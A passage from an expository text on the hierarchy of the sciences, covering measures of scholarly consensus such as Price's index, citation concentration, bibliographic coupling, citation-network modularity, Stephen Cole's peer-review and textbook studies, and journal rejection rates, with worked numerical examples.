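A mean reference age of 5 years gives an index of 63%, close to Price's values for physics, while a mean age of 10 years gives 39%. The baseline for random citing is a special case of the same model, where references decline with age only because fewer papers were published in earlier years. If authors also become less likely to cite a paper as it ages, the two effects combine into a single rate of decline. Researchers can't tell from a reference list alone how much each effect contributes, so they need separate data on how fast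 the number of papers has grown.

Egghe considered a lognormal distribution more realistic. In that model, the number of references first rises with age, because very new papers have had little time to attract attention, and then falls gradually, with a long tail. The index can then no longer be calculated from the mean or median alone. For example, a paper with references aged 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 years and another with references aged 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 years both have a median of 8 years, but the index is 40% for the first and zero for the second. A single statistic for reference age can therefore hide the research front that Price was looking for, and a graph of references by age is more informative than the index, mean or median.

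### Scientometrics measures itself

Price wanted the study of science to become a hard science itself. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he told historians of science that hard scientific understanding had removed many large topics from soft speculation, and he presented his own results as an attempt to do the same for the behaviour of science. When the journal *Scientometrics* began in 1978, with Price as one of its editors, he hoped the field would be a relatively hard social science. In 1994 Wouters and Loet Leydesdorff used the index to test whether it had become one. They found an index of 43.0% for the journal's first 25 volumes, close to Price's average for the social sciences. The journal's index was also very stable over time.

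Wouters repeated the analysis for his thesis, using 779 articles and notes with 11,285 usable references. He got 41.73% by Price's method and 47.76% by Moed's. The result differed slightly from the 1994 figure because he changed how he excluded references with impossible dates. By the boundary that Jones, Chapman and Woods used, *Scientometrics* is a hard science at 43.0% or 47.76% and a soft one at 41.73%, but a field's classification should not depend on such a difference.

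The scores behind this average are also very unevenly distributed. In 128 of the papers every reference was recent, and in 29 none were. Very short reference lists probably explain some of these cases, since a note with one reference can only score 0% or 100%. Without these two groups, the average by Moed's method would fall from about 48% to about 39%.

Wouters also plotted the references by age. The number of references peaked at two years, as Price's theory predicts, but then declined only gradually, and Wouters saw no clear immediacy effect. He concluded that the field has no clearly defined research front and that old publications still matter. Among neighbouring journals, the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science* had an index of 45.8%, which didn't differ significantly from that of *Scientometrics*, while *Social Studies of Science* had a significantly lower one,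 36.8%.

Schubert and Maczelka had found that the same journal's index rose from 35% in 1980–81 to 42% in 1990–91, and inferred that the field had moved slightly towards the natural sciences. Wouters objected that the index fluctuates from year to year, so two measurements may not be enough to establish a trend. His yearly series showed neither a rise nor a fall, so by this measure the field had not become harder in the journal's first fifteen years.

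## Citation concentration and shared references

Price's index uses only the dates of cited works, so two physicists can have equally recent reference lists without a single paper in common. If researchers in a field agree on what matters, they should cite much of the same work, and a small part of the literature should receive a larger share of the citations than in a field where researchers disagree.

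Citation concentration is how unequally a field's citations are spread over its papers or authors. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for the inequality of incomes. To calculate it, rank the n papers from least to most cited. If xᵢ is the number of citations to the paper in position i, and μ is the average number per paper, then

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n²μ)

Suppose two fields each have five papers with a total of 20 citations. For each field, the multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and n²μ is 100.

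| | Citations to each paper | Weighted sum | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | −8 − 6 + 0 + 10 + 24 = 20 | 0.20 |
| Field B | 0, 1, 1, 2, 16 | 0 − 2 + 0 + 4 + 64 = 66 | 0.66 |

The coefficient is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations. Its maximum is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five papers and almost 1 for a large field. If concentration reflects consensus, researchers in field B, who give 16 of their 20 citations to one paper, agree more than those in field A.

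However, the Gini coefficient doesn't account for who cites what. If half the authors in a field cited only one classic and the other half cited only a rival one, the coefficient would be very high even though the field had split into two camps.

### Overlap between reference lists

Bibliographic coupling can reveal such a split because it compares papers in pairs. Two papers are linked if they cite the same source, and the strength of the link is the number of sources they share. If paper A cites sources 1, 2, 3 and 4, paper B cites 3, 4, 5 and 6, and paper C cites 7 and 8, then A and B have a link of strength two, and C has no link to either. Long reference lists are more likely to overlap, so analysts often divide the number of shared sources by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. For A and B this gives 2/√(4 × 4), or 0.5. In the field with two rival classics, about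 half of all pairs would share nothing, and a map of the links would show two separate clusters.

*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* calls shared references perhaps the most direct expression of scholarly consensus. But two papers may also share references because one author copied them from the other paper. Fanelli and Glänzel therefore compared shared references in twelve disciplines using papers published almost simultaneously. This rules out copying between the sampled papers, though two authors may still have copied from the same older review.

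Shannon diversity measures how widely references are spread over different sources, usually journals. If pⱼ is the share of references that go to journal j, the diversity is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

A paper with ten references, two to each of five journals, has a diversity (H) of ln 5, or about 1.61. A paper with eight references to one journal and one to each of two others has a diversity of about 0.64. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally used journals that would have the same diversity, which is 5 for the first paper and about 1.9 for the second.

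Fanelli and Glänzel, in *A Bibliometric Test of the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, an earlier report of preliminary results, expected harder fields to concentrate their literature in fewer journals. In a sample of 1,200 papers with 35,844 references, papers with more diverse sources did tend to come from softer fields. The regression coefficient was −0.53 (standard error 0.09) after allowing for the number of references and other features of the papers. They tried three measures of diversity and reported the one with the clearest results, which probably makes the effect look somewhat stronger than it is. Journal diversity also depends on how publishers have divided up a field. Astronomers publish mostly in a handful of large journals, so their references would have low diversity even if they disagreed with most of what those journals contain.

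### Natural and social sciences compared

In their 1978 study, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Lorraine Dietrich found little difference between fields in how recent references were. They also did not find that citations were consistently more concentrated in the natural sciences than in the social sciences.

A much larger dataset gives a similar result. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) analysed the citations to more than 27 million papers. One of its measures was the percentage of papers needed to account for 80% of the citations that a year's papers received within two years. A smaller percentage means greater concentration.

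| Field | Papers from 1990 | Papers from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fields | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |
| Humanities | – | 7.2% |

Citations were more concentrated in the social sciences than in the natural sciences in 1990, and equally concentrated in 2005. The humanities were by far the most concentrated, probably because, as Larivière and colleagues suggest, humanities scholars tend to cite books, so most articles in their fields get no citations at all. The comparison is therefore poor evidence against the hierarchy hypothesis. It does strongly suggest that raw concentration is a bad way to rank fields, since using it to measure consensus would imply that literary critics agree more than chemists.

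Studies of shared references fit the hierarchy better. Fanelli and Glänzel cite earlier work that found that shared references were more unequally distributed in physics than in psychology, and that citation networks were more coherent in biophysics than in economics and sociology. These studies compared only two or three fields each, so they can't show whether the sciences form a steady order.

### Papers become more equal while authors become less equal

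Larivière and colleagues found that citations had spread across more papers, contrary to the sociologist James Evans's 2008 claim that researchers concentrated their citations on fewer papers as journals went online. At the start of the twentieth century, 10% to 20% of papers received a citation within two years. By 2005, the figure was 80% in medicine, 60% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55% in the social sciences.

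Larivière and colleagues also used Evans's own measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the papers' shares of all citations. It fell too, but this is weak evidence. If N papers have equal shares, the index is N × (1/N)², or 1/N, so it halves when the number of papers doubles. They acknowledged that the index fell simply because the number of papers grew.

The decline in concentration was uneven. In medicine and the natural sciences, citations became more scattered until the 1960s, more concentrated until about 1990, and then more scattered again. Larivière and colleagues suggested that these changes follow the growth of the literature with a lag of about 15 years. That explanation is more plausible than consensus falling, rising and falling again at the same times in both medicine and the natural sciences.

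Much of the dispute over trends in citation concentration is about how to treat papers with no citations. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, showed that including or excluding these papers can reverse the measured trend. Suppose the five papers in a field have 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 citations in one period, and five later papers have 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. The Gini coefficient across all the papers falls from 0.60 to 0.37. Without the uncited papers, it rises from 0 to 0.37, because the earlier figure then covers only the two papers with five citations each.

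The same thing happened in real data for 1980 to 2020. When Kozlowski and colleagues included uncited papers, concentration fell by 5% to 8%. When they counted only papers that appeared in reference lists, which excludes uncited papers, it rose by 4% to 7%. The share of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of this decline to the growing number of papers from Europe and Asia.

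The argument for including uncited papers is that journals accepted them and they belong to the scholarly record. That makes sense for a study of inequality, but a decline in uncited papers is weak evidence of whether researchers agree on the important ones. The share of citations that goes to the most cited papers is more relevant to consensus. With a two-year citation window, the top 1% of papers received about 10% of citations throughout the period, while the share of the top 10% fell from 50% to 44%.

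Citation inequality among authors, by contrast, has risen. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) covers 4 million authors and 26 million papers. Between 2000 and 2015, the most cited 1% of authors increased their share of citations from 14% to 21%, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

Both trends can hold because authors differ in how many papers they write and how many they share. Imagine ten people who each write one paper, and each paper receives ten citations. Citations are then spread equally across both papers and authors. If the head of their laboratory becomes a co-author of all ten papers, that person has 100 citations while everyone else has 10, even though the papers still have ten each. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports that inequality among authors rose along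 with collaboration and the number of authors per paper. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* also names large teams and the merging of research fields as possible causes, but says more research is needed to establish the link.

Citation concentration among authors is a worse indicator of consensus than concentration among papers, because co-authorship can change it a lot. Nielsen and Andersen's sample also can't be used to compare the natural and social sciences, because all 118 of its disciplines are natural or medical.

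### Large fields and their canons

A field's size can make its researchers appear to agree. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field produced more papers, a larger share of its citations went to the papers that were already most cited. The change was large in electrical and electronic engineering.

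| Papers published that year | Citations to top 0.1% of papers | Citations to top 1% | Citations to bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The most cited papers also became harder to displace. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most cited papers in each field and correlated each year's ranking with the next year's. Their model predicts a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers were cited as often each year as the year before, while those just outside the top 1% lost about 17% of their citations each year.

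These findings are compatible with those of Larivière and colleagues because the two studies counted different citations. Larivière and colleagues followed the papers of a single year for a short time, while Chu and Evans counted the citations made in a given year, including those to old classics. Authors can spread their citations more evenly over new papers while still citing the same old ones. The two studies probably also treated uncited papers differently, since the bottom half of papers could hardly receive 43.7% of citations unless Chu and Evans left out papers with no citations that year.

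Their explanation is that researchers can't read everything in a large field. Readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors cite the famous ones to show where their work belongs. New ideas also compete for attention, so it is hard for any of them to spread through the whole field. Neither process requires authors to agree with the papers they cite.

Fields tend to grow as they age, so the apparent effect of size could be due to age. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans included the year in the regression and found that a tenfold increase in papers still raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also compared citations by the same authors in electrical engineering at different times. When the field was ten times larger, a given author's citation was about two percentage points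 more likely to go to one of the top 1% of papers. New researchers with different habits are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the pattern.

Chu and Evans concede that they can't directly rule out that small fields explore several approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. Growth would then result from consensus, and concentrated citations would be a fair sign of that consensus. Until someone can separate these explanations, it is safer to compare fields of similar size.

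### Divisions in a citation network

In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) studied individual questions instead of whole fields. They wanted to find out when researchers stopped disputing a claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, without asking experts to judge the papers.

The method starts with the papers on a question and the citations between them. A computer program divides these papers into communities, groups with more links among themselves than to other papers. There are many ways to divide a network, so the program searches for a division with high modularity. This compares the share of links that fall within communities with the share we would expect if each paper kept its number of links but they connected at random. If we ignore which paper cites which, the formula is

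Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number of links inside a community, d is the number of link ends in that community (a link inside it contributes two ends), and the sum runs over all communities.

Suppose a citation network has two groups of three papers, with three links inside each group and one link between the groups. The network has seven links, and each group has seven link ends, so the modularity is 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. If later citations add three more links between the groups, the modularity of the same division falls to 2 × [3/10 − (10/20)²], or 0.10.

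Shwed and Bearman repeated the analysis over time. They assumed that scientists mostly cite papers they agree with, so rival camps should form separate communities that merge as consensus develops. They therefore interpreted a lasting fall in modularity as the end of a dispute. The idea draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's description of a settled fact as a black box, which later researchers use without reopening.

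According to a project summary on the grants website Grantome, Shwed and Bearman tested the method on six questions that scientists now consider settled, including whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it doesn't). They then applied it to two claims they classed as contested at the time: that mobile phones cause cancer and that the MMR vaccine is related to autism. The settled cases are a fairly lenient test, because Shwed and Bearman already knew how each dispute had ended.

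*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a 2012 reply to critics, described three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raised new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s went in cycles around the same old questions. Research on autism and vaccines had a flat pattern, which the paper attributed to scientists responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. A public controversy can therefore continue without researchers being similarly divided. A single measurement can also mislead when a field follows a spiral, since researchers may divide over a new question after settling an old one.

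In *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) criticised the use of citation networks to measure consensus, because some citations are hostile and a missing citation need not mean disagreement. Epidemiologists and chemists who study tobacco might all accept that smoking causes cancer but rarely cite each other, which would make the network look divided. It would look united if two groups constantly cited each other's papers to attack them. When Bruggeman and colleagues extended the method to include negative links, even a small proportion of these changed the communities significantly. They concluded that unless the method separates negative links from positive ones, the communities represent specialised subfields and not opposing camps.

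Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the procedure. They added that separating positive from negative citations would require expertise, which would bring back the judgement they were trying to avoid. That is a good practical reason to leave out the distinction, but it doesn't show that a fall in modularity reflects agreement.

*Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* used bibliographic coupling to follow two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008. Modularity generally rose, but it dropped sharply in both journals after they began putting discipline-like labels on their articles in the late 1990s. This editorial change is unlikely to have settled any scientific dispute, so a drop in modularity may not indicate greater consensus.

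### Prestige and search tools

An objection to all these measures is that authors may cite the same papers because those papers are famous or easy to find. In 1968, Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which scientists who are already well known receive extra recognition for their work. Search tools could strengthen this effect by listing highly cited papers first.

Larivière and colleagues found that citation concentration fell as journals went online. This is some evidence against a large effect of search tools, because concentration should have risen if the tools strongly favoured a few papers. But the study had no data on which papers were available online, so a larger change in the opposite direction could have hidden a modest effect. Search tools are also less of a problem when comparing fields at one date. They could explain why physicists share more references than psychologists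 only if the two groups searched differently or their tools worked differently.

Prestige is harder to dismiss, because it may vary between fields in the same way as consensus. Researchers who all cite the same eminent people may agree about whose work matters, or whose work they have to mention, without agreeing that it is right.

Bibliographic coupling can partly correct for the effect of fame by giving less weight to references that nearly everyone cites. If two authors both cite an obscure paper, fame is unlikely to be the reason, though they may cite it only because they work on the same narrow topic.

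## Stephen Cole's studies: agreement in the core, dispute at the frontier

Citations show which work researchers use, but not how good they think it is. The American sociologist Stephen Cole spent seven years comparing the natural and social sciences. Some of his evidence came from scientists' judgements of their colleagues and of research proposals. He rejected the hierarchy hypothesis for new research, but not for the established knowledge that students learn.

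*The Hierarchy of the sciences* (Cole, 1983) started from the received view that physics has more developed theory, more mathematics, more consensus and better predictions than sociology. On this view, its old work also goes out of date sooner and its knowledge grows faster. If so, physicists should agree more than sociologists about which colleagues do good work, which contributions matter and which proposals deserve money. They should also absorb new findings faster, but the 1978 study of reference lists by the Coles and Dietrich had already found little difference on that point.

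### Ratings of colleagues

Cole asked scientists in several fields to rate colleagues in their own field and to name the people who had contributed most to it. The spread of the ratings measures disagreement. Suppose five chemists rate a colleague 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, while five sociologists rate one of theirs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The standard deviation is about 0.5 for the chemist and 1.4 for the sociologist. If the hierarchy hypothesis is right, the average standard deviation over many names should also be higher in sociology than in chemistry, and a few people should receive most of the nominations in physics, while sociologists should spread theirs more widely.

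Cole found no systematic difference between the natural and social sciences in either respect. This is evidence that sociologists can agree on who does good work, but weaker evidence about whether they agree on theories. Two sociologists who reject each other's theories may both admire a third for the quality of her data. Some nominations, like some citations, may also just reflect fame.

### Two sets of reviewers for 150 proposals

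The best-known evidence comes from a 1981 study by Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) posts research proposals to specialists, and a programme director then decides which to fund. The study used 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three programmes: chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences repeated the postal review with new reviewers. Each proposal therefore had two independent sets of ratings, each from between three and four reviewers on average.

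Cole, Cole and Simon ranked the 50 proposals in each programme twice, once using the average rating from each set of reviewers. They counted a reversal whenever a proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which happened to 25% of the proposals. Two unrelated rankings would give 50%, so they concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on chance.

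The differences between programmes matter more for the hierarchy hypothesis than the overall rate does. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, reports how closely the two sets' average ratings correlated. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, gives the reliability of a single reviewer, which is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers' ratings of the same proposals.

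| Programme | Single-reviewer reliability | Expected correlation between averages | Observed correlation between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dynamics | .25 | .54 | .60 |
| Solid-state physics | .32 | .62 | .62 |
| Economics | .37 | .67 | .66 |

The expected values come from the Spearman–Brown formula. If two single reviewers correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k reviewers should correlate at

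R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The table uses k = 3.5. Economists agreed with each other at least as much as chemists and physicists did, whereas the hierarchy hypothesis predicts that they would agree less.

Harnad, a psychologist who edited the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, thought the word "reversal" made ordinary disagreement sound dramatic. He pointed out that the count of reversals adds no information beyond the correlations, and a rough calculation supports him. If the average ratings follow a normal distribution, the share of proposals that land in opposite halves is arccos(R)/π. For correlations between .60 and .66, this gives 27% to 30%, close to the 25% in the study. Using more reviewers would lower the share. In solid-state physics, reaching a correlation of .90 would take about 19 reviewers per proposal, and about 14% of the proposals would still land in opposite halves.

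The claim that half the outcome is luck is also debatable. Harnad squared the correlations, which leaves 56% to 64% of the variation not shared between the two sets of reviewers. But if the two sets are interchangeable, the correlation itself, without squaring, estimates how much of the variation in one set's average ratings comes from the proposals. That leaves 34% to 40% that depends on which reviewers were chosen.

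Harnad also doubted that a change in ranking would always have changed the funding decision. Programme directors read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings. In earlier NSF data, average ratings accounted for 92% of the variation in funding decisions in chemical dynamics but only 70% in solid-state physics. In economics, an advisory panel supplemented the postal reviews, a step the 1981 study didn't repeat. Real programmes also funded fewer than half of new proposals, between 36% and 41% in 1975.

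The funding rate has little effect on the total share of decisions that would be reversed. With a correlation of .62, about 29% of proposals would get the opposite decision if the programme funded half of them, and about 27% if it funded 38%. At the 38% rate, however, about 36% of the successful applicants would lose their grants.

### Why physics might have looked no better than economics

The small samples might explain why economics did as well as physics, which none of these objections does. With 50 proposals, a correlation of .60 has a 95% confidence interval from about .39 to .75. Another programme would have needed a correlation of about .80 to be clearly higher, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gradient. However, Lee reports a similar pattern at the Australian Research Council, where single-reviewer reliability was .19 in the physical sciences and .21 in the social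 sciences and humanities.

A more serious problem is that researchers and institutions had already filtered the proposals. Reliability depends on how much the proposals differ from each other, as well as on how much reviewers disagree:

reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers of the same proposal)

In solid-state physics, the variance between reviewers of the same proposal was about 50, on a scale that ran from 10 for poor to 50 for excellent. If two fields both had this variance between reviewers, but the variance between proposals was 25 in one and 50 in the other, their reliabilities would be .33 and .50, even though the reviewers disagreed by the same amount. If physicists rarely submit a proposal that colleagues would consider incompetent, while economists submit a wider range of quality, economics will seem to have more consensus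 than it does.

Selection may also hide disagreement. People who reject a field's basic assumptions are unlikely to apply to its main funding programme, and programme directors are unlikely to pick them as reviewers. An economics programme might therefore show good agreement among mainstream economists without showing how many economists are outside the mainstream.

Reviewers can also disagree for good reasons. Lee notes that the people who choose reviewers may want one for theoretical expertise and another for statistics, and their ratings will differ if a proposal is strong in only one of these. She also applies Kuhn's observation about theories to peer review. Scientists who agree that accuracy or novelty matters can still disagree about which work is accurate or novel, because they differ on what it should be accurate or novel about. Low reviewer agreement is therefore compatible with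 a shared paradigm, so we cannot infer from the .32 in solid-state physics that physicists lack one.

### What the textbooks showed

Cole found a much clearer difference between fields in their undergraduate textbooks. Physics and chemistry textbooks relied on old work, and their contents changed little over the decades. Textbooks in the soft sciences tended to rely on more recent work, as the encyclopedia article *Hard and soft science* also reports. A physics student in the 1970s would have learned mostly the same mechanics and electromagnetism as one in the 1950s, while a sociology student would have met many studies that weren't in the earlier textbooks.

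Recent references in textbooks suggest a soft science, because few older results have lasted well enough for later authors to keep them. Price's index counts recent references in journals as a sign of a hard science, so applying it to textbooks without reversing the interpretation could make sociology appear harder than physics.

The comparison has weaknesses. Sociology textbooks describe present-day society, so they need recent figures on divorce or crime even if the theories haven't changed. Undergraduate physics stops well short of current research, while an introductory sociology course may discuss studies from the past few years. A textbook can also stay the same because teachers don't want to rewrite their lectures.

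Comparing rival textbooks from the same year would be a better test of agreement. If ten authors independently chose the same theories and model studies, it would be hard to attribute the overlap to changes in society. Including more fields, such as biology, would also help.

### How work passes from frontier to core

In *Making Science* (1992), Cole explained why the textbooks differed so much when the ratings and reviews did not. He divided scientific knowledge into a core and a research frontier. The core is work that has passed evaluation and everyone in the field accepts as true and important. The frontier is everything still under evaluation. Textbooks mostly contain the core, while reviewers of grant proposals judge plans for work at the frontier. On this account, physics has a large core and sociology a small one, but physicists and sociologists disagree to a similar extent about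 new work.

A new result starts at the frontier, where other researchers may test it, build on it or, most often, ignore it. If they keep finding it correct and useful, it gradually enters reviews and courses, and they stop arguing about it. Only a handful of the thousands of contributions published each year enter the core in this way. *Making Science* was partly a reply to sociologists who held that evidence from nature does not influence the content of science. Cole accepted that new work is often hard to judge, but he thought evidence helps determine what enters the core.

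Two fields can have equal disagreement at the frontier and very different cores if one settles its disputes faster. Suppose each field always has 1,000 disputed claims, because new disputes replace the settled ones. If one field settles ten a year and the other settles one, after 50 years the faster field has a core of 500 claims and the slower field has 50. A researcher who measured only the disputed claims would find no difference between the two fields.

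This is partly circular. If the frontier consists of work that researchers have neither accepted nor rejected, they will disagree about it in every field. The definition does not require them to disagree equally, however, so Cole's comparisons of ratings and reviews still test whether the amount of disagreement differs between fields.

By 2001 Cole was blaming sociology's lack of progress on the absence of a core, a small set of theories, methods and model studies that nearly everyone in the discipline accepts. He argued that a core helps researchers recognise which problems they can solve and choose between them on intellectual grounds. In his view, it also lets them settle theoretical disputes with evidence when they might otherwise fall back on politics or ideology.

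This later argument is hard to reconcile with Cole's earlier results. If physicists can use a large core to judge new work, they should also agree more than sociologists do about work at the frontier. Cole could answer that a core makes disputes shorter but not rarer, because physicists who settle one question move on to another. To test this, someone would have to follow particular claims for years and record how long researchers took to accept or reject them, since ratings from a single date don't show how long disputes last.

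His evidence that the frontier is similar everywhere is also less secure than his evidence that the cores differ. *Hard and soft science* reports the criticism that Cole took his measures one at a time and could have missed a pattern that ran through several of them. If five independent measures each put physics slightly ahead, none might be convincing alone, but the chance of all five doing so when there is no real difference is 1 in 32. This argument doesn't work for the grant proposals, where economics was ahead. But Fanelli's later work on positive results found a gradient in ordinary research papers, and Cole's dispute with the sociologist Lowell Hargens over journal rejection rates was also about whether fields differ at the frontier.

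### A map of core and peripheral concepts

Cole had to infer the core from a few textbooks. In a 2024 study, Kara Kedrick, Ekaterina Levitskaya and Russell Funk looked for it in the abstracts of about 583,000 physics papers from 1965 to 2016, across ten subfields, and about 2 million social science papers from 1992 to 2016, across 24 subfields. Carnegie Mellon University's *Networks of Concepts Demonstrate How Scientific Knowledge Grows* summarises the study.

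For each subfield and year, a program extracted noun phrases from the abstracts to represent concepts and linked two concepts if they appeared in the same abstract. It then searched the network for cores, which are groups of concepts with many links to each other and to peripheral concepts. The peripheral concepts have few links to one another. A subfield can have several cores.

Kedrick and colleagues measured how much each core changed from year to year, which they called churn:

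churn = 1 − (core concepts that were also in the core last year / all core concepts this year)

If 20 of a core's 50 concepts were not there the year before, its churn is 0.4. Churn fell over time in both the physical and the social sciences, so the cores became more rigid. The cores also made up a shrinking share of all concepts, because the periphery grew.

The differences between physics and the social sciences partly support Cole. Core concepts were older on average than peripheral ones in physics but slightly younger in the social sciences, which resembles the contrast between the textbooks. Core concepts in physics were also a little more likely to stay in the core the following year, at yearly rates of 58% to 66%, compared with 50% to 61% in the social sciences. These ranges overlap, and the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the textbooks.

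The number of cores fits the hierarchy hypothesis less well. It rose in the three main branches of physics and fell in economics and psychology. If a single core means a united field, economics and psychology were becoming more united while physics was dividing. However, physics had about as many cores as the program found in networks with randomly rearranged links, so the rise is probably noise.

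Kedrick and colleagues also found that physics subfields with fewer cores used more words that express consensus. They could test this only in physics, where the database consistently marked citations within abstracts. Their list of consensus words includes "agreement" and "confirm", but also "develop", "apply" and "benefit", which authors can use without agreeing with anyone.

The main difficulty is that a concept can be in the core of this network without being core knowledge in Cole's sense. A phrase gets into the core when authors mention it alongside many others, and they may do so because they are arguing about it. The study also dropped phrases that appeared in more than 1% of abstracts, which probably removed some of the most basic ideas in each field. Other basic ideas would be missing because authors no longer need to mention them. The map therefore shows which concepts are central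 to research at the frontier, and is only indirect evidence of what researchers have settled.

### Which part of a field an indicator samples

Cole's distinction means that a measure of a field's consensus is hard to interpret unless we know whether it describes the core or the frontier. Textbooks and degree requirements mostly reflect the core, while reviews of proposals reflect the frontier. Reference lists mix the two, because one paper may cite both a classic and a result from last month. Lodahl and Gordon asked their respondents about consensus over "paradigms", which probably made them think of the core. That could explain why Lodahl and Gordon found such a large gap between physics and political science, while the NSF reviewers showed none between physics and economics.

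Comparing one field's core with another's frontier can create or exaggerate a gap in consensus. Physics will seem to have far more consensus than sociology if we compare what physicists teach undergraduates with what sociologists argue about in this year's journals, but the difference might be very small if we compare this year's journals in both fields. A new field without standard textbooks is especially hard to place, because almost everything we can count in it comes from the frontier, where Cole found that even physics and sociology look much alike.

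## Journal rejection rates and reviewer agreement

Manuscripts submitted to journals are new work that the field has not yet judged, so the decisions of editors and referees are evidence about the research frontier. Physics and sociology journals reject very different shares of the manuscripts they receive, though their decisions should be similar if Cole is right. Zuckerman and Merton (1971), in *Patterns of Evaluation in Science*, wrote to the editors of 117 journals and got usable rejection rates for 83 of them.

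| Field | Journals in sample | Average share of manuscripts rejected, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 1 | 20% |
| Geology | 2 | 22% |
| Physics | 12 | 24% |
| Biology | 12 | 29% |
| Geography | 2 | 30% |
| Chemistry | 5 | 31% |
| Anthropology | 2 | 48% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 5 | 50% |
| Psychology: experimental and physiological | 2 | 51% |
| Economics | 4 | 69% |
| Psychology: other branches | 7 | 70% |
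| Sociology | 14 | 78% |
| Political science | 2 | 84% |
| Philosophy | 5 | 85% |
| Language and literature | 5 | 86% |
| History | 3 | 90% |

If a low rejection rate means high consensus, these figures fit a split between natural and social sciences better than a steady progression from hard to soft. The rates for physics, biology and chemistry are within seven percentage points of each other, and chemistry is slightly above biology. The rate for sociology is more than 45 points higher. Journals in mathematics, the first science in Comte's hierarchy, reject half of their submissions.

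Similar differences appear within fields. Eleven of the twelve physics journals rejected between 17% and 25% of submissions. The twelfth, the *American Journal of Physics*, which mostly publishes articles about the teaching, history and social side of physics, rejected 40%. In anthropology, the *American Anthropologist* rejected 65% and the *American Journal of Physical Anthropology* 30%. Zuckerman and Merton concluded that more humanistic journals reject a larger share of submissions.

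One of their checks probably made the pattern look a little tidier than it was. When the editor of a chemical physics journal reported a rejection rate of 75%, they asked him about the odd figure and learned that he had given the acceptance rate by mistake. They would have been less likely to query an error that fit the pattern.

### From rejection to disagreement

One argument that high rejection rates reflect low consensus is that authors can tell when a paper is inadequate, and hold it back or improve it, if everyone in their field shares the same standards, but will submit papers the editor considers hopeless if standards vary. One editor, whose journal rejected 90% of papers, turned down about 40% of submissions immediately as unpublishable anywhere. Another, whose journal rejected 85%, thought about 20% of submissions were too poor to send to a referee.

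A high rejection rate reflects disagreement between authors and referees. It doesn't imply that the referees disagree with each other. Two referees may easily agree that an amateurish paper is bad, so a journal could have both a very high rejection rate and excellent agreement among its referees.

Authors' habits also affect rejection rates. *Getting Science Papers Published*, Anderson's news article in *The Scientist*, reports a point made by Hargens, a sociologist at the University of Illinois. He said that physical scientists more often put their work through several reviews before they submit it, from grant applications to informal comments, so colleagues may already have stopped many of the weak papers. In sociology, Merriman (2020) links how journals operate to competition for academic jobs and rising expectations of publication for tenure, which give authors a reason to submit more.

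Resubmission raises the rate further. Suppose every journal in a field rejects 75% of the papers it receives, and authors resubmit each paper until a journal accepts it. Each paper then goes to an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 journals, and every paper is eventually published even though the field's rejection rate is 75%.

Zuckerman and Merton attributed only part of the pattern to consensus. They thought science journals also had more space. Physics articles were short, and authors often paid the publication costs from research grants. Between 1950 and 1965, the number of pages published each year in *The Physical Review* and its offshoot *Physical Review Letters* more than quadrupled, while membership of the American Physical Society rose 2.4 times. Membership of the American Sociological Association grew two and a half times over the same period, but its official journal stayed about the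 same length.

Journals also differ in how they handle doubtful papers. Editors at high-rejection journals seemed to prefer the risk of rejecting a good paper to that of publishing a bad one, while editors at low-rejection journals seemed to prefer the opposite. One journal that rejected only a fifth of its submissions usually published a paper if the first referee liked it, and the editor consulted other referees if the first didn't.

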